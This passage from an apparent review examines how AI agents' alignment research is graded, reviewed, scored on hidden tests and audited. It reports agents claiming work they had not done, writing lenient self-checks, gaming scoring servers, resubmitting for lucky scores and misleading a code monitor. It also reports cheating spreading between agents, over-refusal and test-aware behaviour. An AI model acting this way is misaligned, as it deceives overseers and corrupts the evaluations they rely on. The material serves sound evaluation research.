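None of the 135 papers, 15 from each of nine agents, met all the conditions. Only one came with all the required records, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper did not match its code or its numbers contradicted the logs. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers. It met 84% of the individual conditions for a successful follow-up, compared with 80% for Opus 5.5 and 60% for Opus 4.8.

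The headline result is partly due to strict grading, because a paper fails if it misses a single condition. If a checklist had 40 independent items and an agent had a 98% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 40 only 45% of the time. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the conditions in each category, four of Astra's 15 papers met the scientists' criteria for success. The grader was also a version of Astra, so the grades could have been biased in favour of Astra's papers.

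The logs show some of the same weaknesses as the shadow evaluations. In a sample of 64 runs, Lee and colleagues found 34 in which the agent recognised a shortfall but wrote it up instead of fixing it. In 58, the agent was too lenient in checking its own work. For example, Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then built its completion check from that schedule, so the check reported that all 41 runs were done. Agents did no better on the projects where they ran longer, which supports Kirgis and colleagues' view that more time would not have rescued their two papers.

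The two studies seem to conflict on honesty. All 15 papers by Opus 4.8, the model in the main shadow evaluations, failed Lee and colleagues' integrity check, and nine claimed work the agent had not done. The conflict arises partly because a careless mismatch between paper and code fails the check even if the agent had nothing to gain from it. But false claims of completed work are harder to excuse, and they suggest that two clean runs were too few to show how Opus 4.8 usually behaves.

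### Can AI reviewers tell good papers from bad?

Careful expert review is slow, so it would help a lot if AI systems could do it. In the shadow evaluations, the agents got feedback from a subagent that saw only the finished paper and NeurIPS's review form, and from up to three outside reviewing tools. The subagent raised many of the same problems as the human experts. For example, it pointed out that the personas agent had hand-picked its traits and that a fixed list of words might measure a text's topic rather than its style.

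The AI reviews were less useful for deciding what to do next. They listed the most damaging problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated all of them as about equally important. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the subagent never recommended acceptance, but its usual verdict was "Weak Reject", which was milder than the experts' verdicts. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave this recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports, although the other reviewers disagreed.

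Kirgis and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper. Both papers were bad, so a program that rejects every paper would also have been right about them, and the result doesn't show how often the reviewers reject good papers.

Yamada and colleagues tested their Automated Reviewer, which combines five AI reviews into one decision, on both accepted and rejected papers. They compared its decisions with ICLR's on papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in the model's training data, and used the second committee from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment as a human benchmark. The likelihood ratios in the table are calculated from the error rates in this test.

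| | Human committee | Automated Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted papers that it also accepted | 48% | 83% |
| Share of rejected papers that it accepted | 17% | 52% |
| Likelihood ratio of its acceptance, in favour of the paper | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Likelihood ratio of its rejection, against the paper | 1.6 | 2.8 |

The program separated the papers about as well as people did, with the same AUC of 0.65, but it was much more lenient. Its rejections were fairly informative, unlike its acceptances. The comparison is rough because the papers came from different conferences. It also treats one committee's decision as correct, though the NeurIPS experiments show how noisy such decisions are.

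A more recent test used papers that differed more clearly in quality. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, picked ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2021 and 2022 that stood out as strong or weak by their citations, awards or review scores. They counted how many problems each AI system found in each paper. The best system, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, averaged 22 comments on weak papers and 16 on strong ones. In pairs of one weak and one strong paper, the weak paper got more comments 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

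AI reviewers can tell better papers from worse ones to some extent, but 83% is probably optimistic for ordinary use. Separating the best papers from the worst is easier than judging those in the middle. The figure fell to 66% when randomly chosen award-winning or highlighted papers were compared with randomly chosen rejected ones. The papers and their reception had also been public for years, so the models may have learned which ones were famous. Citations, one of the measures of quality, also poorly predict whether a finding replicates.

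Nguyen and colleagues also inserted errors into papers from eight fields, including false claims, faulty reasoning and flawed experimental designs. The best system found 71.6% of them, and six models together found 83.3%. These rates are useful for a cheap first check, but combining six models also combines their false alarms. False alarms were already among the most common complaints from OpenAIReview's users. Inserted errors may also be easier to find than the errors in AI-written papers, because the agent that wrote the paper has usually had the chance to remove those a similar model would notice.

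Other studies have also found that AI reviewers raise false alarms. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists compared AI and human reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. They judged GPT-5.2's review to be at least as good as the best human review for 49% of the papers, and at least as good as the worst for 73%. The AI reviewers raised more significant points than people did, but were more often wrong. In *CoCoReviewBench*, a benchmark of 3,900 conference papers, Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) likewise found that AI reviewers make incorrect criticisms and invent things. They warn against grading AI reviewers by their overlap with human reviews, which often miss some of a paper's problems and are sometimes mistaken.

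Authors still seem happy with AI feedback. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) summarises trials at two 2026 conferences in which 92% of participants found the feedback helpful, and 35% of those with theory papers found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. An author who knows the work can quickly discard a wrong comment and benefit from a right one, but this is harder for someone deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar paper.

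The choice of reviewer can also decide the outcome. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Gemini 4 Argon gave one of the five papers 6 out of 10 and requested minor revisions, while Muse Wonder gave it 4 and suggested rejection or major revision. The two reviewers also differed on how far a reader could verify the papers' claims from the text alone, with average ratings of 4.3 and 2.8 out of 5. A developer could therefore try several tools and report only the most favourable review. To prevent this, whoever relies on the review should choose the tool before seeing any results, and find out how often it accepts papers known to be bad.

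### Do the authors understand their own paper?

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying a different approach for 2027. Its *Explaining the New Policies* describes the problem as a flood of papers whose authors may not understand them. AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that make progress on important open problems, or even solve them, without knowing the area or why the question matters. Such an author can't answer questions at the conference and may not know whether a proof contains a gap.

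The programme committee therefore adopted several new rules, which it regards as experiments. Each author may appear on at most five submissions. Submissions carry their authors' names. STOC posts the submissions publicly, partly to discourage rushed drafts and partly so that reviewers can use language models without breaching confidentiality. STOC's *Call for Papers* adds that every listed author must be human and takes responsibility for the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it.

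Every submission also needs a video in which at least one author explains the results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for 20 to 30 minutes with the speaker visible. The production can be basic and AI may help with the slides, but a person has to give the talk. Authors can't use the video to correct an error or supply a missing proof. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

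A good explanation is harder to fake than a well-written introduction, and somebody who can explain each step of a proof has probably checked it. But the rule has weaknesses. Authors had two weeks between the paper deadline and the video deadline, long enough to learn a script that a language model wrote. Viewers of a recording also can't ask follow-up questions, which would expose a memorised talk much faster. And an author who understands an argument can still miss a flaw in it.

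The idea could still be useful for alignment research that AI agents produce. Before relying on an agent's result, a developer could require an employee to explain it to colleagues and answer their questions, with the original code and data at hand. This would take far more time per paper than an AI review, so it would make sense mainly for the few results that a deployment decision depends on. It would also reveal when nobody at the company understands such a result.

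The cap on submissions has not kept numbers down. STOC received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, but its public list has 1,665. Watching each video once would take roughly 700 hours, or about seven for each of the 99 committee members. ICLR, which according to STOC went from 20,000 submissions to 60,000 in a year, now also has a cap of 20 papers per author, and only one for people who have never published at a major conference in the field. Rabani, Canetti and Servedio's *FOCS community survey*, open until January 2027, asks researchers how FOCS, another theory conference, should change its own review process. STOC will announce its decisions on 1 February, so nobody yet knows whether the videos helped reviewers find papers that their authors did not understand.

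## Scoring methods on tests the agents cannot see

When an AI agent submits a training method, a developer can train a model with it and score that model on test data the agent never saw. This check takes few enough resources to repeat for hundreds of methods. Anthropic used it in two 2026 studies with agents it calls automated alignment researchers (AARs).

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The April study was about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this set-up and its score, the performance gap recovered (PGR). The score depends on three accuracies:

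1. Teacher: the weak model, after training on correct answers.
2. Student: the strong model, after training on the teacher's answers, mistakes included.
3. Ceiling: the strong model, after training on correct answers.

The formula is

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

PGR is calculated by dividing by the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the ceiling, so measurement errors matter more when the gap is small. A one-point error in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points, but by 0.2 when it is five points.

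When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. It recovered much less when predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a similar preference task to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. A student model with 4 billion parameters learned from a teacher with 0.5 billion, then had to pick the better of two chat replies. Each agent worked in its own sandbox and started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. The agents invented methods, ran experiments and shared their findings and code.

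Two researchers on the study had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. But the agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight-hour days for a week would work about 110. The researchers were also tuning known methods, so 0.23 doesn't show what they could have scored by inventing new ones.

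The agents never had the correct answers to the test questions, but they could send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked and got a PGR back each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set, which is data researchers use to choose between methods. Scores on a validation set tend to be too high, because the best-scoring method may have been lucky or may fit the quirks of those questions. The score of 0.97 therefore needed checking on other data.

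### From chat to code to a production model

Wen and colleagues tested two ideas that the agents had found on the chat data on two new tasks, judging maths solutions and judging code. They allowed themselves to retune each method's settings but not to change the method. Anthropic reports that the best idea scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, and that the code score was still twice the human baseline. The other idea scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. It depended heavily on the strong model's own guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code than for maths.

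They then tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset about which replies people find helpful. The idea was to estimate how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, for example from the teacher's confidence and whether the strong model gives the same label, then use Bayes' rule to correct the labels before training. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

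The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* and Anthropic's own summary both say that the winning method was the one tried in production. But the method that Wen and colleagues describe trying had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, so the method that scored 0.97 apparently never had a production trial. The failure is also hard to interpret, because Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the strong model's preferences too crudely, by asking for a single letter, A or B, and that a richer way of asking might have worked. Still, they conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets the agents worked with.

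### Why an ordinary test missed the shortcuts

The agents also found several ways to raise the score without getting the student to learn from its teacher. Some exploited patterns in the data that happened to correlate with the right answers. Others kept whichever training run happened to score best, recovered hidden answers from the scores the server returned, or worked out the answers without using either model. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught using these hacks. None of the researchers had predicted them, and after they patched the environment the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

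Researchers often try to expose shortcuts with an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differ systematically from the training data. For example, an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them will fail on photographs of cows on a beach. Wen and colleagues tested methods on maths problems from a different competition and on code problems harder than those in training, but methods that relied on shortcuts still passed.

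Solutions based on shortcuts passed because the new problems had the same accidental patterns as the old ones. In maths, the most common answer to a problem was usually the correct one. A student that always chooses the most common answer will do well on any set of problems where this holds, whichever competition they come from. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) gives the same explanation, that the shortcuts fitted both the training data and the held-out data.

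An out-of-distribution test can therefore expose a shortcut only if it breaks the pattern the shortcut uses, and the people who design the test may not know what that pattern is. Moving a method to a different task is a better check because the same accidental pattern is less likely to occur there, so the scores of 0.94 and 0.47 are more informative than a high score on harder problems of the original kind. Wen and colleagues also ran the main search on the chat data because it was more resistant to such shortcuts.

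Agents that share their work can also spread cheating. In experiments from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 94% of agents cheated on a programming problem after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. However, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

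### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used a design that was harder to game. It covered ten problems that developers already measure with public benchmarks, including deception, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each problem, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, looking for ways to train a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) to behave better. Each method got about 30 minutes on one GPU.

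The agents handed over a trained model instead of a list of predictions. A separate program then tested it on three to five benchmarks whose names the agents knew but whose questions they never saw. Agents also had to describe each method before seeing its results and get its code past an AI monitor. On each benchmark, the score was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

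closed fraction = (trained score − untrained score) / (perfect score − untrained score)

If the untrained model scores 0.4 out of 1 and the trained one 0.7, the method has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks by taking the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gaps has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. If a method leaves just one benchmark unimproved, its overall score is zero.

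The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking. On deception the figure was 82%.

Scoring on several benchmarks is important because a method can do well on one and fail on others for the same problem. When Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on only one benchmark for prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads), the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other prompt injection benchmarks it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the model got worse. They repeated the experiment with three teams working on jailbreaks, each scored on a different benchmark. Each team did well on its own benchmark, but on the benchmarks it had not optimised for, the winning methods' average change in score was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

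### Testing the winners on something new

Chen and colleagues also gave each problem a hidden benchmark, which the agents' instructions never named. It had to measure the same mechanism as the visible benchmarks, but in a different domain or with new scenarios. For deception, all the benchmarks involve a model that lies under pressure. Lying on instruction is a different mechanism, so a benchmark for it would not have qualified as the hidden test. This makes the test fair to the method, but a pass provides little evidence about other forms of deception.

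For all ten problems, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If the methods had no effect there, the chance of this result would be about one in a thousand. This is good evidence that the improvement usually extends beyond the visible questions.

A method can score well on one hidden benchmark and still fail on others. The prompt-injection method that failed on two unseen benchmarks closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the study's hidden benchmark for that problem, so anyone who had checked only InjecAgent would have concluded that the method generalised well.

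Chen and colleagues also ran a more open-ended test with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. For each problem, they tested whichever of the leading methods scored best on the hidden benchmark. Because the hidden benchmark was used to choose the methods, it served as a validation set, and Petri provided a fresh test. Models trained with the chosen methods were safer than the untrained model for almost every problem and conversation length.

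For two of the problems, they also used Petri on methods from further down the leaderboard. Lower scores are safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle of the leaderboard | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Reported winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On deception, the winner closed 82% of the gap on the visible benchmarks and lowered the Petri score by 1.8 points out of a possible 6.5, or 28%. On prompt injection, the winner closed 79% of the benchmark gap and achieved 86% of the possible reduction in Petri score. The comparison is rough because the scales differ, but it shows that similar benchmark scores can go with very different amounts of improvement in open conversation.

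Methods at the top of the leaderboard also did little or no better on the unseen tests than those in the middle. Chen and colleagues suggest that optimising for the visible benchmarks may do little to make models safer, or that such small models may already have been about as safe as they could get. With only four methods for each of two problems, they can't tell which explanation is right.

Each chosen method also improved results on the hidden benchmark when applied to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the original. The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards.

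### Side effects that the capability check allows

Chen and colleagues rejected methods that damaged general abilities, because a developer could make a model perfectly safe by making it useless. They tested knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following on 200 or 300 questions each. A method failed if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the interval for the untrained model's score.

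This rule misses fairly large losses. With 200 questions and an accuracy of 70%, each interval extends about 6.4 points either way, so two intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are nearly 13 points apart. Chen and colleagues put the detection limit at roughly 11 to 13 points and say that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

Instruction-following got worse with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five cases. Each drop is small enough to pass the check, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance. Anthropic's summary that the agents' fixes did not degrade capabilities is therefore too generous.

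Models can also look safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. Chen and colleagues checked for this separately in the experiment with single jailbreak benchmarks. On one benchmark, the methods that failed the check had closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. The problem recurred when they had agents work on ten types of harm at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring submission got 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests, and the best submission that passed every check got 21.6.

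### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written about one of the problems. The participants had up to eight hours per idea and described their methods in detail. Chen's team then implemented each method and trained it with three random seeds.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers tackled, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

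Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison, mainly because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents could read each score and try again, roughly 150 times per problem. This was a serious handicap for the researchers because the geometric mean gave zero to any idea that failed on even one of the four benchmarks.

Anthropic's summary makes the difference between the agents and human researchers look larger than it was. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20%, but the 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human ideas. When Anthropic compares the agents' best method with the best human idea, the agents' advantage is only about a fifth.

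### The best of 150

Even if the researchers had been able to revise their ideas, the agents' score would have been biased upwards, because it is the highest of about 150 noisy measurements. Suppose, for example, that all 150 methods have a true score of 70 and that random noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 2 points. The method with the luckiest measurement will come top, with a score above 70.

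The more methods are compared, the more noise tends to inflate the highest score. If the noise follows a bell curve, the highest of four scores is on average 1.03 standard deviations too high, and the highest of 16 is 1.77 too high (Hu and Tang, 2026, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*). The same calculation for 150 methods gives about 2.6. With a standard deviation of 2 points, that is an error of about 5 points, so if all 150 methods have a true score of 70, the winner will appear to score about 75.

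A fresh test removes this bias. The winner's luck on the first set of questions doesn't carry over to a new set, so its expected score on the new questions is 70, its true value. The new score is still noisy and might be 68 or 72, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

This works only if nobody uses the fresh test to make another choice. If a developer scores ten equally good finalists on new questions and reports the highest result, that result will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high, or 3 points in this example. Chen and colleagues avoided this by using the hidden benchmark to choose a method and Petri to judge it.

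The bias is smaller when the methods really differ in quality, because the winner is then more likely to have won on merit. Hu and Tang's formula for independent errors can be written as

expected overstatement = k × e² / √(s² + e²)

where k is the multiplier for the number of methods, e is the standard deviation of the noise, and s is the standard deviation of the methods' true scores. With 150 equally good methods, s is zero and the formula gives 2.6 × 2, the same 5 points as before. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the overstatement is 2.6 × 4 / 10.2, or about 1 point.

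The August results are probably closer to the second case. On deception, scores ranged from barely above zero to 82%, a far wider spread than noise of a few points could produce. Luck in the selection may have added a few points to the winning scores, but it can't explain most of the improvement. It could easily have determined which of the leading methods came first.

Real searches are more complicated than this calculation because agents build on earlier winners and reuse the same questions. Hu and Tang had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scored best. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on unused questions. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher. Testing the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias, but individual estimates of the improvement were still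 off by about 6 points, so a fresh test has to be reasonably large to evaluate a single method reliably.

Agents can also exploit the noise. In 26 of the 39 cheating attempts that Chen and colleagues confirmed, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Even without cheating, a favourable random seed can let a worse solution survive the selection, as *AIRA_2* (2026) notes in its discussion of agents in machine-learning competitions.

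*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) gives some grounds for optimism. Agents searched for better models on eight machine-learning tasks and saw only the validation scores. Another AI system then summarised each winning strategy in at most 32 tokens, or a couple of dozen words. New agents given only this summary and the training data could largely match the original results. Such a short summary can hold little information about the quirks of particular validation questions, so most of the gains must have been real.

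The researchers also deliberately caused overfitting by giving agents the validation data and telling them to maximise the score at all costs. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. Those gains disappeared when a fresh agent tried to reproduce them from a short summary. The summary test is a useful extra check because it caught every case of overfitting, though it also wrongly flagged 9% of the honest results.

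Hu and Tang's more worrying figures are compatible with this, because their validation sets were far smaller. Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 examples for most tasks, so the standard error was at most 0.7 points. Chen and colleagues' benchmarks averaged about 200 examples each, much closer in size to Hu and Tang's largest set.

### A trial on an early version of Claude

Anthropic eventually wants AI systems to help align more capable successors, so Chen and colleagues also tried a weaker model as the researcher. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, saved after the model had learned from some alignment data but before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method.

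In about 60 hours, the AI system tried more than 50 solutions. The best one closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. It used a dataset of only about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic describes the process as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

This result is weaker evidence than the tests on small models. Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score, and the final figure of 65% also came from Petri, so there was no fresh test to correct for selection or for methods that suit Petri's style of questioning. The efficiency comparison is also uneven, because Sonnet 5 had to improve only ten kinds of behaviour, while production training has to prepare a model for everything its users might do. A natural next step would be to score both versions on an audit that nobody used during the search.

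### What a hidden test leaves open

A good score on a well-run hidden test shows that a method improves the tested measure, for the tested model, on questions nobody used to develop the method. That would be a strong result for most machine-learning papers, but the decision to deploy a model depends on further claims.

Scoring a training method on a hidden benchmark assumes that the model will behave the same way in use as it does on the test. The benchmark is hidden from the agent that designs the method, but the model under test sees every question and may recognise it as a test. As peralice found, Fable 5.2 cheated far less often on a task when told it was part of a benchmark. In their runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model show more signs of knowing it was under test, but this catches only awareness that appears in the conversation. They also did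 not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could undo them before a model is released.

Hidden tests can also miss rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, a benchmark with 200 questions has only a 2% chance of showing it, even if every question is realistic. Yet a model that has a million conversations a day would do it about 100 times a day. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or because earlier models showed them too rarely for anyone to build one. An agent that works by raising scores then has nothing to work on, and a hidden test can't reveal that anything is missing.

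The weak-to-strong study is limited because its small models stand in for people and for systems more capable than people. Burns and colleagues point out that weak models may make different mistakes from human supervisors. A future model may also be very good at predicting human judgements and learn to reproduce the errors in those judgements, while today's student models may not be comparably able to imitate a weak model. A PGR of 0.97 with one pair of small models can't show how much these differences matter.

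Calculating the PGR also requires correct answers, both to score the student and to find the ceiling. Burns and colleagues had these answers because they chose tasks that people can still do, but they note that nobody will have them for tasks that people cannot evaluate.

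## Auditing code, logs and claims

A hidden test measures only what a method achieves. An auditor has to compare the agent's paper with the records of the work to find out whether the agent followed the rules while developing the method and whether the paper describes it correctly.

### What the records contain

Besides the paper, an auditor can look at:

- Code: this determines which data the experiment used and how it calculated the score.
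- Run logs: these list the experiments that ran and their results, including any that the paper leaves out.
- Written reasoning: many models work through a problem in text before they act, and this text often gives the motive for a choice.
- The order of decisions: timestamps and saved versions of files can show whether the agent picked its hypothesis or its measure of success before or after it saw the results.

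A finished paper shows very little about the order in which the agent made its decisions. A report of one successful experiment reads the same whether the agent planned that experiment from the start or picked it from twenty it had run.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found this problem in two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. They gave both systems an invented classification task that could not have appeared in the models' training data. To see whether the systems secretly trained on the test data, they flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that a classifier that had not trained on them could not be expected to score above 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data. But when choosing which experiments to report, both favoured those with good test scores, even when the training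 or validation results were weak. The systems also sometimes made up datasets, or used only part of the data they had been given, without mentioning it in the papers they wrote.

Luo and his coauthors then had a language model judge whether runs contained flaws like these. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. If it was equally accurate on flawed and sound runs, a warning based on the paper alone was 1.04 times as likely for a flawed run as for a sound one, and a warning based on the paper, logs and code was 2.8 times as likely. Luo and his coauthors recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code for any research that an AI system conducts on its own.

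### A description frozen before the result

Chen and colleagues built several such checks into their August study, in which Claude Opus 4.8 agents trained small models to behave better. Before each training run, the agent had to write a "mini-paper" that explained why its method might work, cited at least five related papers, gave the training objective as an equation, and described the data and settings. The agent also had to declare that the method used no benchmark data. The system froze the text and later posted it unchanged with the score, so the agent could not adjust its explanation to fit the outcome.

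A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or took its training data from the agent or a larger model. Another monitor compared the code with the mini-paper and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way, or if the mini-paper left out something needed to repeat the run. The scoring program accepted only approved code, and an agent that made any change to its code had to apply for approval again.

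This comparison does not guarantee that every detail in a mini-paper is right. Chen and colleagues later extracted the training set size from 1,449 of the mini-papers, but cautioned that the code might have loaded a different number of examples.

The procedure resembles preregistration, because the agents committed to a method before they saw its result. They also could not choose how to analyze the result, because a separate program calculated the score. The procedure is stricter than preregistration in one respect, since every scored method in the August study stayed on the leaderboard, while a human researcher can quietly drop a preregistered study that fails.

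In other respects, freezing the descriptions is weaker than preregistration. The mini-papers did not predict a particular result, so no score could contradict them. The agents wrote most of them after seeing how earlier methods had scored on the same benchmarks. Freezing the descriptions also does not correct the upward bias from reporting the best of about 150 methods.

A high score also doesn't confirm the explanation in the mini-paper. For example, an agent may expect its method to reduce sycophancy by teaching a model to keep its position when a user objects. If the score goes up, the method worked on the benchmark, but perhaps for a different reason.

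### What the 2.4% leaves out

After each run, Chen and colleagues also scanned the complete record of the agents' work, including their written reasoning, covering all 1,601 methods. The records were too long for a model to read at once, so Claude Sonnet 5 read them in chunks and rated each chunk from 1 (no suspicion) to 5 (the agent actually cheated). A rating of 4 or 5 on any chunk flagged the whole record. Opus 4.8 then read each flagged record in full to confirm that the agent had tried to cheat.

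The scan found cheating attempts in 39 cases, or 2.4%. Most were the resubmissions of unchanged methods described earlier, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The other 13 cases are more serious because the agents tried to imitate a benchmark in their training data or to mislead the monitor that reviewed their proposals. Only one of the 39 attempts, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a winning method.

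The 2.4% includes only the attempts the scan detected. If the scan catches half the attempts, the true rate is 4.9%, and if it catches one in ten, the true rate is 24%. Having Opus 4.8 read the flagged records can remove false alarms, but it can't recover attempts that Sonnet 5 missed.

The finding that no winner cheated has the same weakness, and choosing methods by their scores makes it worse. Suppose that undetected cheating raised the scores of 2% of 150 methods. Those three methods would probably be near the top. A better reason to trust the winners is that they also improved the models' behaviour on tests the agents never saw.

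Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. They expect that an agent optimizing harder for its score could interfere with the evaluation itself, so the rate may not stay low.

### Errors planted in the record

Measuring how many errors an audit misses requires knowing where the errors are, so Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted some when they tested auditing in *DiscoveryAgent*. DiscoveryAgent is a research system in which a scientist can choose or rewrite the next hypothesis after each round of experiments. A lead agent sends requests to other agents, which write code or search the literature. After each request, the system saves the agents' conversations and the results so far, and labels each version of the code with the request that produced it. A separate audit agent can search these checkpoints to find, for instance, which analysis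 supports a claim. In the experiments with planted errors, it could read the records but not change them.

The first experiment was fully automated. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's report on classifying variable stars, and 50 each from reports on the same task by two other systems, Kosmos and a general coding agent. They falsified half the claims in each set, and did this five times with different selections. The eight types of change included altered numbers, exaggerated effects, deleted caveats and claims of validation that never took place. An auditor then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. It ran on GPT-5.6 models because Claude models had inserted the errors.

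The results are given as F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged claims that are false, with recall, the share of false claims that the auditor flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The auditor scored 0.965 using GPT-5.6 Sol and DiscoveryAgent's records, about what it would get by catching 24 of the 25 false claims and wrongly flagging one true claim. When it had only the reports, it scored 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67. However, an auditor without records could reasonably answer "uncertain", which the scoring counted as missing the error.

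Half the claims in this test were false, which makes a flag look more reliable than it would be in ordinary use. Suppose an auditor catches 96% of false claims and wrongly flags 4% of true ones. If only 2% of claims are false, a flagged claim has a 33% chance of being false. The audit would still save a lot of work, because a person would have to check only about 58 of every 1,000 claims.

The auditor did worse with the records of the other two systems, where the evidence was often present but hard to find. The falsified Kosmos report gave the share of data available in one colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Three of six auditors missed this because the true figure was in a separate file, which the dataset summary only pointed to. In the coding agent's report, all three auditors missed the removal of a warning that the agent had chosen and evaluated its model on the same data. The evidence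 for that warning was scattered across separate experiments. A missing caveat is hard to detect because everything left in the report may be true.

The three systems' false claims may have differed in how hard they were to detect, so Queen and colleagues had language models rate the difficulty of each error with the system's identity hidden. Within the difficulty levels the systems shared, auditors still caught a larger share of the errors with DiscoveryAgent's records. This supports the view that well-organised records make errors easier to find, though the system's developers also ran the test.

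### Reviewers with and without an audit agent

The second experiment tested whether the audit agent helps people. Language models generated 75 false changes to a paper about one of DiscoveryAgent's protein projects and rated each as easy, medium or hard to find. Queen and colleagues removed the easy ones, the duplicates and those that would be almost impossible to find in the time available. They planted the remaining 36 in the paper.

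Eight reviewers each had one hour to find errors, with access to the paper and its code. Four of them, chosen at random, also got the checkpoints and the audit agent. The others could search the code by keyword but were not allowed to use AI tools.

| | Paper and code only | With checkpoints and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per reviewer | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |
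| Share of reported problems that matched a planted error | 4.8% | 42.4% |

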